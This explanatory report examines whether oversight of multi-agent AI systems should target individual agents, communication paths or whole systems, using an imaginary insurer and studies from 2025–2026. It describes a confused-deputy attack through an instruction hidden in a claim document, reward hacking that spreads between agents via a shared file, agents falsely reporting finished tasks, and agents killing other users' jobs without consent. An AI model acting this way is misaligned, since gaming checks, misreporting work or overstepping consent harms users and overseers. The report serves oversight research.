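# Choosing what to oversee in multi-agent AI systems: the agent, the communication path or the whole system

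## What does it mean to choose a unit of oversight?

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and some now run several together, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. Whoever is responsible for such a group has to decide what to set rules for, keep records of, test and be able to intervene in. This is the unit of oversight, and it might be each agent, the routes by which agents affect one another, or the whole group.

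The choice matters because harm can arise from interactions between agents that each pass their own checks. One answer, based on reports, standards work and experiments from 2025 and 2026, is that oversight should apply to the communication paths between agents. Few experiments have tested that answer directly.

### Agents, instances and arrangements

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is a program that runs the loop: it turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the outcome back to the model as new text. It can contain approval checkpoints, where the loop halts until a person agrees. The scaffold is further software that gives the model particular tools, a memory or a planning module.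 Reid and colleagues define an agent by the loop, so software that sends each incoming document through a model once and then stops is not an agent.

*Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) traces the idea of an agent to the 1990s, when Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined it as a computing system in an environment that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. For Botti, even a thermostat illustrates the cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting. Earlier researchers also built formal languages for messages between agents, in which a question or an offer had a fixed form. Agents built on language models often exchange ordinary prose instead, which is much harder to check.

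An operator can run many copies of one design. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own context (the text the model is processing at that moment), and Reid and colleagues count each instance as a separate agent. Two copies of the same claims agent can therefore hold different information about the same claim, but any flaw in their shared design is present in both.

Multi-agent systems have a few common arrangements. In a pipeline, each agent passes its work to the next in a fixed order. In another arrangement, used by some coding tools, an orchestrator agent divides a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. In a third, peers exchange messages with no agent in charge, for instance by discussing a question and voting. The arrangement determines how much there is to watch. Ten agents have nine connections if they form a pipeline or an orchestrator with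 nine workers, but forty-five if they are peers who can all reach one another. If the ten agents in the pipeline share a file that all of them can read and change, they can also all affect one another.

Reid and colleagues call any connection between agents a link, whether it is a message, a structured call from one program to another or a shared file system. This report uses the term "communication path" instead, meaning any route by which one agent's output can change another's behaviour. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) uses "path" differently, to mean the sequence of steps that a single agent takes in carrying out a task.

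### An insurer with three agents

An imaginary insurer uses three AI agents to handle claims. An intake agent reads what customers send and opens a case file. An assessment agent compares the claim with the policy and decides how much to pay. A payment agent sends the money. The agents exchange messages, and all three can read and change the case file.

Project Nemo, which the insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* lists seven agents. A planner starts the work, and a cyber agent monitors data security. Separate agents check coverage, weather and signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the sum, and an audit agent summarises the others' decisions for a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*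 reports that processing time fell from around seven days to less than one. Because the staff member reads a summary that an agent wrote, the problems they can catch depend partly on what the other agents passed along.

The imaginary insurer is less cautious and lets its payment agent release up to 5,000 dollars without a signature. After a pipe bursts, a customer writes that repairs will cost perhaps 4,000 dollars, but that the plumber hasn't confirmed this. The intake agent attaches the letter to the case file and enters 4,000 under "repair cost". The assessment agent reads the entry, finds that the policy covers burst pipes up to 10,000 dollars, and sends the payment agent a message approving 4,000. The payment agent pays that amount, but the plumber's bill comes to 2,500.

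An overseer who checks the agents one at a time may well find nothing wrong. The intake agent filled in every field and used a figure that appeared in the letter. The assessment agent applied the policy correctly to the figure it had. The payment agent sent an approved sum, within its limit, to the right account.

An overseer of the paths instead has a record of what the intake agent wrote into the file, which entries the assessment agent read, and the message that followed. That record shows the 4,000 going from file to approval to payment, but not whether anyone confirmed it. A rule requiring every amount to be labelled "confirmed" or "estimated" could stop it at the first step. Reid and colleagues recommend a control of this kind, the structured handoff, in which agents pass named fields instead of free prose. Their example is also a claims desk, with fields for the claim number, policy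 number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. Those fields alone would have let the 4,000 through, because all of them would have been filled in, so somebody has to think of adding the label beforehand.

An overseer who watches the paths will also miss things. The record of the paths doesn't show why the doubt was lost. The explanation, if there is one, is in the intake agent's own record. If the intake agent had wrongly labelled the figure "confirmed", the handoff would have looked perfect. A stricter test of the intake agent, comparing the entry with the letter, would have caught the mistake without any record of the paths. The case for overseeing paths is strongest for failures that no such test would find.

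### Six candidates

The agent and the path are two of six units that come up in the debate. The table gives one rule that the imaginary insurer might use for each unit.

| Unit | A rule attached to it |
|---|---|
| The model | The insurer may build agents only on a language model that has passed a fixed set of safety tests. |
| The agent | The payment agent may not release more than 5,000 dollars without a person's signature. |
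| The path | No amount may pass from the intake agent to the assessment agent without the label "confirmed" or "estimated". |
| The whole system | After any change to any agent, the insurer must run all three together on a thousand old claims and compare the payouts with the correct ones. |
| The deploying organisation | The insurer must name an executive who answers for its agents, and must keep a procedure for reporting incidents. |
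| The outcome | The insurer must put right any wrong payment or refusal within thirty days, whichever agent caused it. |

Existing law already uses some of these units. The European Union's AI Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), classifies high-risk AI systems by their intended use and identifies models that pose systemic risk mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The paper argues that both classifications come too early for agents, whose risks keep changing after training and after the product reaches the market. A "system" in the Act is a product, while the whole system in the table includes every agent that can affect the others, whoever supplied it.

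Entity governance means rules that apply to the organisation. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats these rules as a foundation for others, since a firm's incentives and internal procedures shape how it handles every risk. The paper also acknowledges that they don't work well in settings where responsibility is spread across many parties, and that they can become a box-ticking exercise.

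The single agent is perhaps the most familiar unit, but even for single agents, public safety information is sparse. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 45 fields of public information on each of 30 widely used agents. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. Only four agents had a safety document written for the agent itself and not just for the model inside it. Some of this information is missing because control is divided. A business that builds an agent on a supplier's platform cannot inspect the model, and the supplier cannot foresee every use.

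For a rule that can sit on a path, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, offer a worked-out design. They work for a vendor, SuperAgentX AI, and what they describe is a proposal. Every request goes first to a piece of software outside the agents, the policy kernel, in a standard form: who is asking, for what action, on what resource, in what context. The kernel then computes

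Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

where q is the request, Π the set of policies in force, d the decision, and Γ a set of obligations that come with it. At the insurer, q might be the assessment agent's request that the payment agent pay 4,000 dollars on a given claim. The decision d could be "allow", and Γ could contain two duties, to obtain a person's approval and to write an entry in the audit log. The kernel does not depend on the agent's own reasoning to apply the rule. Its designers mean it to govern tool calls and access to memory as well, so the same machinery would serve rules on single agents.

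An overseer can choose more than one unit. A rule on a communication path, for example, is of little use unless the overseer can identify agents and record which one sent each message. The choice of unit determines where the main effort goes and who can carry it out.

### Where the question came from

Much of the present debate starts from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. In it, Hammond, Chan and colleagues complained that "Today's AI systems are developed and tested in isolation", although these systems would soon interact with one another. They sorted the failures of groups of agents into three modes, according to the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

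Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. The burst-pipe claim is a small example. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ, as when a customer's agent and the insurer's agent deadlock over a settlement that both sides would have accepted. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, especially in markets. If two rival insurers' pricing agents settled into quoting the same high premium, they would be colluding, even if no person had told them to.

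Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can produce these failures:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows what another does not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours bad behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
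- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make credible promises, or make threats that are too credible;
- emergent agency, where goals or abilities appear in a group that no member has alone;
- multi-agent security, meaning new openings for attack.

Several of these depend on the connections between agents as much as on the agents themselves. An inspector could examine every agent in a network and still not know which ones exchange messages. The taxonomy lists ways to fail but leaves open whether a rule should apply to the agents, the connections between them or the whole system. It was also largely a forecast. The Cooperative AI Foundation's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

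In 2026, Singapore issued a governance framework for AI agents, and Australia's signals intelligence agency and its Five Eyes partners published advice on adopting them. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on governing single agents. Their own report, published that August, is about what happens between agents. They argue that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so the target of governance has to be the whole system of interacting agents. Yet the central variable in their framework is a property of a single link between agents, the organisational boundary it crosses. A firm can fully govern an internal link, while a link to another firm depends on a contract or a platform's terms, and a link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no governance at all.

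### How common connected agents are

Organisations had many agents in mid-2026 but rarely connected them on purpose, according to Reid and colleagues, who consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. Inside firms, agents mostly helped staff with code, research or scheduling. They interacted, if at all, through the documents, calendars and codebases their users shared. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents. Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs. When one passed a query to a specialist agent, it usually handed over the entire context once, and often only one agent was active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. None of the organisations consulted had deliberately linked agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Project Nemo is consistent with this, because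 all seven of its agents work on one kind of claim.

Older figures are consistent with this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 92.5% of the agents in use served people rather than other software. In 16 of its 20 case studies, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One of those agents, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the coverage first, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The study ended in November 2025, and the paper warns against reading its percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. At the end of that year, Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Six supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, and all six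 were products for businesses.

There are signs that adoption has grown since. *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration* (Trent, 2026) cites usage data from the software company Databricks showing that multi-agent workflows grew by 327% in four months. The figure is second-hand and comes from a vendor, and steep growth from a low base would be consistent with what Reid and colleagues heard. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (October 2026) describes a pattern in which an orchestrator delegates to specialist agents, with separate deployments in several regions of the world.

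For insurers, the quicker change may be coming from outside. Consumers have begun to send their own agents to collect quotes and compare premiums, and some insurers now admit these agents to their sales channels on conditions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). Two months earlier, Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026) carried a warning about such agents. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm that designs its intake agent to deal with people may find it talking to another agent, which leaves the firm with a multi-agent system that it did not plan and only partly controls.

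## Why might checking each agent separately not be enough?

Suppose the insurer adds two agents to the three it already has: a records agent that can read customers' files but cannot send anything outside the company, and a mail agent that can write to any address but cannot open the files. An auditor who checks each agent separately will conclude that neither can leak a customer's medical history. Then the insurer lets the records agent ask the mail agent to send routine letters. Together, the two agents can now read a file and send its contents to a stranger, although nobody at the insurer decided to allow this.

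Dangerous combinations of permissions are easy to miss because each agent's permissions are listed separately. One agent's list contains "read" and another's contains "send", but neither contains the dangerous sequence "read, then send". Five agents that can all reach one another form twenty ordered pairs in which such a sequence could occur, and ten agents form ninety, not counting longer chains.

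### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the exploitation of such a pair a "confused deputy" failure. As Reid and colleagues describe it, an agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it to act on its behalf, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. At the insurer, the mail agent is the deputy. A fraudster could hide an instruction in a claim document to forward another customer's file to an outside address. If the records agent follows the instruction, the mail agent receives an ordinary request from an agent it is meant to serve, and sends a kind of email it is allowed to send.

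The pattern also occurs outside AI, but Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it and delegates the forbidden step.

To refuse the request, the mail agent would need information that the text came from a customer's file and that nobody entitled to ask for it had done so. The request might not include either fact. The insurer could narrow the authority that comes with each request, or restrict the mail agent to a fixed list of addresses. A fixed list is a rule on a single agent and may well be the easier fix, but someone has to look at the two agents together to see that it is needed.

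This kind of leak can happen without a fraudster. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) in which models summarised meetings for several parties and disclosed private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Those models are old now, but a records agent with the same weakness could include private information in a routine letter, and the mail agent would send it.

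### Does safety decompose?

A system can be unsafe even when each agent in it is safe, as the example of the records agent and the mail agent shows. How often this happens in real systems is an empirical question, but Reid and colleagues expect it to be common. They argue that interaction produces kinds of failure that a lone agent cannot have, and that one agent's error can spread or grow as others build on it. They also describe "diffuse causation", where harm results from many individually reasonable actions and there is no decisive step for an investigator to find.

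A defender of agent-by-agent checks could reply that, to an agent, other agents are just one more source of input. On this view, the tests were too narrow, and each agent should be tested on what other agents are likely to send it. This reply has some force against several of the experiments on the subject.

Checking each agent separately cannot reveal the result in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between options, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number in their prompts, and in the other they received different numbers. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers and gave each number to nine agents, so the full set of prompts was identical and only the grouping changed.

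With OpenAI's Sol model, 160 of 216 requests went to option A when the agents in a group shared a number, and 158 did when they had different numbers. Inspecting the agents one by one would have shown practically no difference. Yet groups with a shared number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers completed 7.25. Nine of the groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, and none of the groups with a shared number did. Presumably agents with the same input tend to make the same choice, so whole groups crowd onto one option. Gemini showed a similar pattern, but Haiku chose A in every condition, so different numbers did not improve its results.

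This is a very clear case of a system's behavior that can't be explained by looking at each agent separately, but it is evidence about groups. The agents had the same shared record in both conditions, and nothing they passed to each other was wrong. The result depended on which agents were grouped together.

### Work that falls between agents

Dividing work among agents can also produce a more familiar kind of failure. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars, discharging one cost 500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of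 no more than 1,000 dollars a patient. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would alone bring the average cost across all 100 patients to 1,080 dollars. The agents therefore had to decide how far to put patients ahead of cost.

A project-manager agent split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coder agents, which could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against getting page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of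 the five models (3 points), and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted these gaps from the single-agent results, or the gap on one task from the gap on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams ran the finished software on real data less often than single agents did. They were also less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from the psychology of bystanders. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the recommender task, the explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

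A full record of the communication paths would not have helped much here, because it would have shown eight modules requested and eight delivered. The problem was that nobody ran a particular test, and that omission left no message to inspect. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's modules reliably closed the gap across models. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole product, with authority to change any module, and to give every agent a written safety specification. The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is a reasonable but debatable standard. It is evidence about how a group divides responsibility, and it covers communication paths only as a remedy that mostly failed.

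### Opening and closing the channel

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to testing communication paths, because it compares the same teams with and without a way to send messages. Each agent served a different user, and the users shared a scarce resource. The paper also compares these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user.

In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers each had an agent that submitted overnight computing jobs, and all the jobs drew on one budget that was too small for them. A Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team of agents that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team that could not achieved 7%. Messaging therefore added 23 percentage points, but the team still fell 34 points short of the coordinator. One reason was that many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5,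 the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so checking total value alone would have made the interference look beneficial.

In a second setting, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and teams did worse when their agents could send messages. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messaging and 69.5% with it. However, agents that could not send messages were still connected through shared patient notes and a calendar.

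The most telling result for communication paths comes from a third setting, in which personal assistants arranged a joint food order or trip and one user had a specific request. In 94 to 99% of the runs where an agent placed the order or booking, that agent either belonged to the requesting user or had already been sent the request by another agent. But the request was in the agent's context when it placed the order or booking in only 47 to 67% of runs. The final order honoured the request 56 to 68% of the time when it was in context and 19 to 36% of the time when it was not. An overseer who checked only that the request had been sent would have missed that it was often absent when the agent acted.

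Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases but blocked checkout until the agent had read its pending messages. The order matched the request in 73% of Opus 5 reruns, compared with 46% when they reran the same cases without the block. This was a direct and successful test of a control on a communication path, although the block could equally be called a rule on the agent's checkout tool.

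Communication paths can also carry corrections. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises an experiment by Ou and colleagues (2025) in which agents planned trips under many constraints. Giving the agents a shared notebook that they could add to but not delete from reduced invented details by 18%. With the notebook and an orchestrator to direct the discussion, 25% of plans met all the requirements, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. An insurer that cut every connection it considered risky would lose benefits like these.

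### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The experiments above mostly compare groups with individuals. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) instead changed what agents could read about one another's work and measured how their behaviour changed. Vaid studied reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each working session counted as one agent.

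Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Its instructions were not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made its code return that wrong answer. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file showing each member's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

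Some of the cheating did not depend on teammates. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. A tester who gave a lone agent the exact team instructions would have found this part of the problem.

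The rest did come through the file. In another experiment, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the notes about it in the file. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line that auditors had later overturned that decision reduced this to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer judged the submissions and let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the file still cheated. The label marked cheating as allowed, but the code also showed agents how to do it, and that code stayed in the file after the reviewer rejected it. Catching a bad item on a communication path therefore does little good if other agents can still read it. Timing also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

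Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent read the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

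Whether an agent reports a faulty test also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. For this failure, choosing a different agent would have worked better than any of the changes to the file.

In many of these experiments Vaid planted the file, so each trial tested one agent with a chosen input. This partly supports checking agents separately, because a tester could do the same before deployment. But the tester would need to know what the agent was going to read, and in a working system that depends on what the other agents write. Of the experiments here, Vaid's give the strongest evidence that the content of a communication path changes an agent's behaviour. They don't show how often a first cheat arises in practice, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

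Cheating also carried over more within a conversation than through written notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Research on conformity fits with this. Reid and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues (2025), who found that a range of leading models shifted towards other agents' answers even when those were wrong. They also cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that an agent's confidence in its first answer was closely related to whether it later conformed. An agent can only conform to answers it has seen, so conformity requires a communication path.

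There is also some evidence from outside controlled experiments. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents (six, according to the project's website) email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with them for two weeks, some making ordinary requests and others trying to break things. The eleven case studies include instances of unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise, and another agent might rely on such a report. The study was exploratory, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Many of them also involved a person manipulating an agent and didn't require a second agent.

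### How errors add up along a chain

Even without contagion, small error rates become larger ones when agents work in sequence. Take three agents in a line, each right 95% of the time, and assume that their errors are independent and that a mistake at any step spoils the result. The chance that all three are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

so about 86% of cases end well and 143 in every thousand go wrong, although every agent would pass a test that demanded 95%.

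Suppose a check at each of the two handoffs finds and corrects half of the errors present. The first agent gets 5% of cases wrong, and the first check reduces this to 2.5%. The second agent makes errors in 5% of the cases that were still correct, raising the total to about 7.4%, which the second check reduces to 3.7%. The third agent then adds its own errors, leaving 91.5% of cases correct. The table compares this with some variations.

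| Arrangement of the three agents | Right at the end | Wrong per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 85.7% | 143 |
| A check at both handoffs catches half the errors present | 91.5% | 85 |
| The same, but an error that escapes one check also escapes the next | 90.3% | 97 |
| No checks, but each agent is right 97.5% of the time | 92.7% | 73 |
| A check at both handoffs and another on the final result | 95.7% | 43 |

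Checking the handoffs removes about two-fifths of the failures. It can't catch the last agent's own mistakes, which never cross a handoff, so adding a check on the final result helps a lot. Halving each agent's error rate removes slightly more failures than checking both handoffs, and it requires no oversight of communication paths. Which of these two takes fewer resources will vary from case to case.

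The third row matters because errors are often not independent. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the checker runs on a similar model to the agent it checks, it may miss the errors it is meant to catch. Two agents can be prone to the same errors without ever exchanging a message, because the overlap depends on which models make up the group.

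The arithmetic shows that errors accumulate. Whether a single error grows is a slightly different question, and the answer depends largely on how the agents are arranged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that in a pipeline, one bad search result can contaminate everything downstream. An orchestrator can contain the same error by comparing its workers' results with independent evidence, or spread it by sending every worker the same false premise. In a hierarchy, correct findings from lower-level agents can be lost when a lead agent summarizes them inaccurately. These arguments are based on how the systems are designed and don't include measured rates.

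Researchers first tried to measure the problem by classifying failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures they observed into faults of system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in verifying the result. According to Reid and colleagues, roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, such as when an agent withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, or drifted from the task. We can't tell from this count whether a single agent would have avoided those failures, because the study didn't include one for comparison. Shen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison and found that organisations of agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned. Srinivasan and colleagues took their two software tasks from that work.

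*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the point where an error entered and the point where it showed. Most commonly, an agent formed a mistaken belief about the task and sent it to another agent, and the system then acted on it. In one collection of runs, fabricated facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5, though the second figure is based on only ten cases. Not every hop is a handoff between agents, but an overseer who checks only the agent where the error showed will often miss its source, and a record of the handoffs would help to find it.

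### Evidence that points back to the agents

If errors pass from one agent to another, the agent that starts them deserves particular attention. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a chain of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions, using eight combinations of three models. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. That rate ranged from under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming questions to 40% for GPT-4o on standardised exam questions.

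Barrak's tables imply that the first answer was wrong in 901 of 5,384 runs and the final answer in about 692. The later agents, an executor and a critic, therefore reduced the number of errors by only a little under a quarter. On this evidence, an operator with limited time should test the first agent thoroughly on its own before working on the communication paths.

The case is weaker than it looks, because Barrak assigns blame to the earliest mistake that nobody corrected. If the planner and the executor are both wrong, the planner gets the blame, even if the executor would have made the same mistake without the planner's error. Another result in the study supports paying attention to handoffs. Barrak compared simple chains with chains of the same models that used defined roles and a structured handoff. This change raised an all-Claude chain's accuracy from 61% to 98% on programming questions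 but made no difference on logic questions. The roles, the format and the checking of outputs all changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to the handoff alone.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with information after they have exchanged it. It divides the data for a problem among 2 to 100 agents, lets them communicate freely, and requires every agent to report the complete answer. The agents organised themselves quite well. When the task was to find the largest number, for example, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the efficient arrangement. But they were much worse at getting the answer. The best of the three open-weight models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 37%. On the hardest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data succeeded 73% of the time, while five agents with the same amount of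 data split equally among them succeeded 22% of the time.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to a gap between communication and reasoning, in which agents pass information along competently but fail to combine it. Their logs partly support this explanation. In 29% of the runs they analysed, an agent had received all the data it needed and still computed the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. In 37%, though, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others, in one case after contacting 28 of 100 agents. An overseer could catch this communication failure by counting messages. Checking the communication paths would not reveal the error in the 619 case, because the agent had received all the data it needed.

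## When does a system count as multi-agent?

Any rule for multi-agent systems needs a test for which systems it covers. The imaginary insurer's system, in which three agents share a case file, would count as multi-agent under almost any test. The answer would be less clear if the insurer ran only the intake agent and a customer's own agent messaged that agent.

Official bodies increasingly agree that interaction between agents deserves separate attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several bodies that treat this interaction as a distinct risk, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a category of multi-agent threats that includes false statements that spread between agents, conflicts that end in deadlock, and overloaded resources. There is less agreement about which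 systems count as multi-agent.

### Definitions in use

Reid and colleagues set the lowest threshold. They call a system multi-agent if it has more than one agent and "those agents can affect what each other does or knows", so one connection of any kind is enough.

"Each other" suggests influence in both directions, but in a pipeline it often runs only one way. The insurer's assessment agent reads what the intake agent wrote and may never send anything back. Elsewhere, Reid and colleagues describe agents whose decisions depend on "or influence" the decisions of others, which includes one-way influence. This broader reading is more useful for oversight, because one-way paths alone carried the unconfirmed 4,000 dollars from the case file to the payment agent. By this reading, a multi-agent system has two or more agents, at least one of which can affect what another does or what information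 it has.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets no explicit threshold for when a system counts as multi-agent. Section 1.1.2 describes multiple agents "set up to work together" and gives three patterns: sequential (roughly a pipeline), supervisor (roughly an orchestrator with workers) and swarm (roughly a group of peers). In all three, someone has designed the agents to work together.

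Section 1.2.3, on risks, which IMDA added in version 1.5 (May 2026), is broader than the three design patterns. One of its examples is a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while a revenue protection agent blocks them. Another is a set of pricing agents, used by different organisations, that "could observe each other's prices and converge on higher prices". Nobody set those pricing agents up to work together, so a definition based on the three design patterns would exclude them, even though the framework gives them as an example of multi-agent risk.

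The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans separate security guidance for single agents and for groups. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single-agent system as one that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. Its description of a multi-agent system is nearly identical, but refers to "multiple agents working in concert taking action to operate cooperatively" and adds "coordinate actions" to the list of abilities. Cooperation therefore separates the two categories. Read literally, the multi-agent description excludes two rival agents, and probably also two office assistants that keep overwriting each other's changes.

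Older academic definitions often required more than a connection between agents. In a 1998 survey for *AI Magazine*, Katia Sycara listed four characteristics of multi-agent systems: each agent has incomplete information or abilities, nothing controls the system as a whole, data are decentralised, and the agents compute asynchronously. A system in which an orchestrator assigns every task and collects every result arguably fails the second condition, although this is now one of the most familiar multi-agent designs. A 2008 textbook by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown instead defines multi-agent systems as those containing several autonomous entities with different information, different interests, or both. This covers a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that have no intention of cooperating. These researchers were defining a field of study, so doubtful cases did little harm, but a regulator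 would have to decide them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation made a more recent attempt in *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo it announced on 2 September 2026. The memo grew out of a workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, at a Paris conference on safe and ethical AI. Forty experts in policy, ethics, law and technical research took part, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026).

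The announcement does not state the thresholds, but it lists shared terminology among the field's basic needs. It describes the problem as "complex interactions between systems developed and operated by different actors", which emphasises agents from different organisations. NIST, by contrast, describes agents that work towards goals together, as a single organisation's agents usually do.

### What each threshold measures

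These definitions combine several properties that can vary independently: how many agents there are, whether they are linked, whether they share a task or data, how autonomous they are, how strongly they influence one another, and whether they belong to different organisations.

The number of agents is a poor test of whether a system is multi-agent unless the agents are also linked. One reason the number matters, according to IMDA, is that the possible outcomes grow exponentially as agents are added. If each of ten agents can take one of three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. But this becomes a problem mainly when the agents react to one another. If they can't affect one another, and their actions don't combine to cause harm, a tester can examine each agent's three actions separately, which takes only 30 checks.

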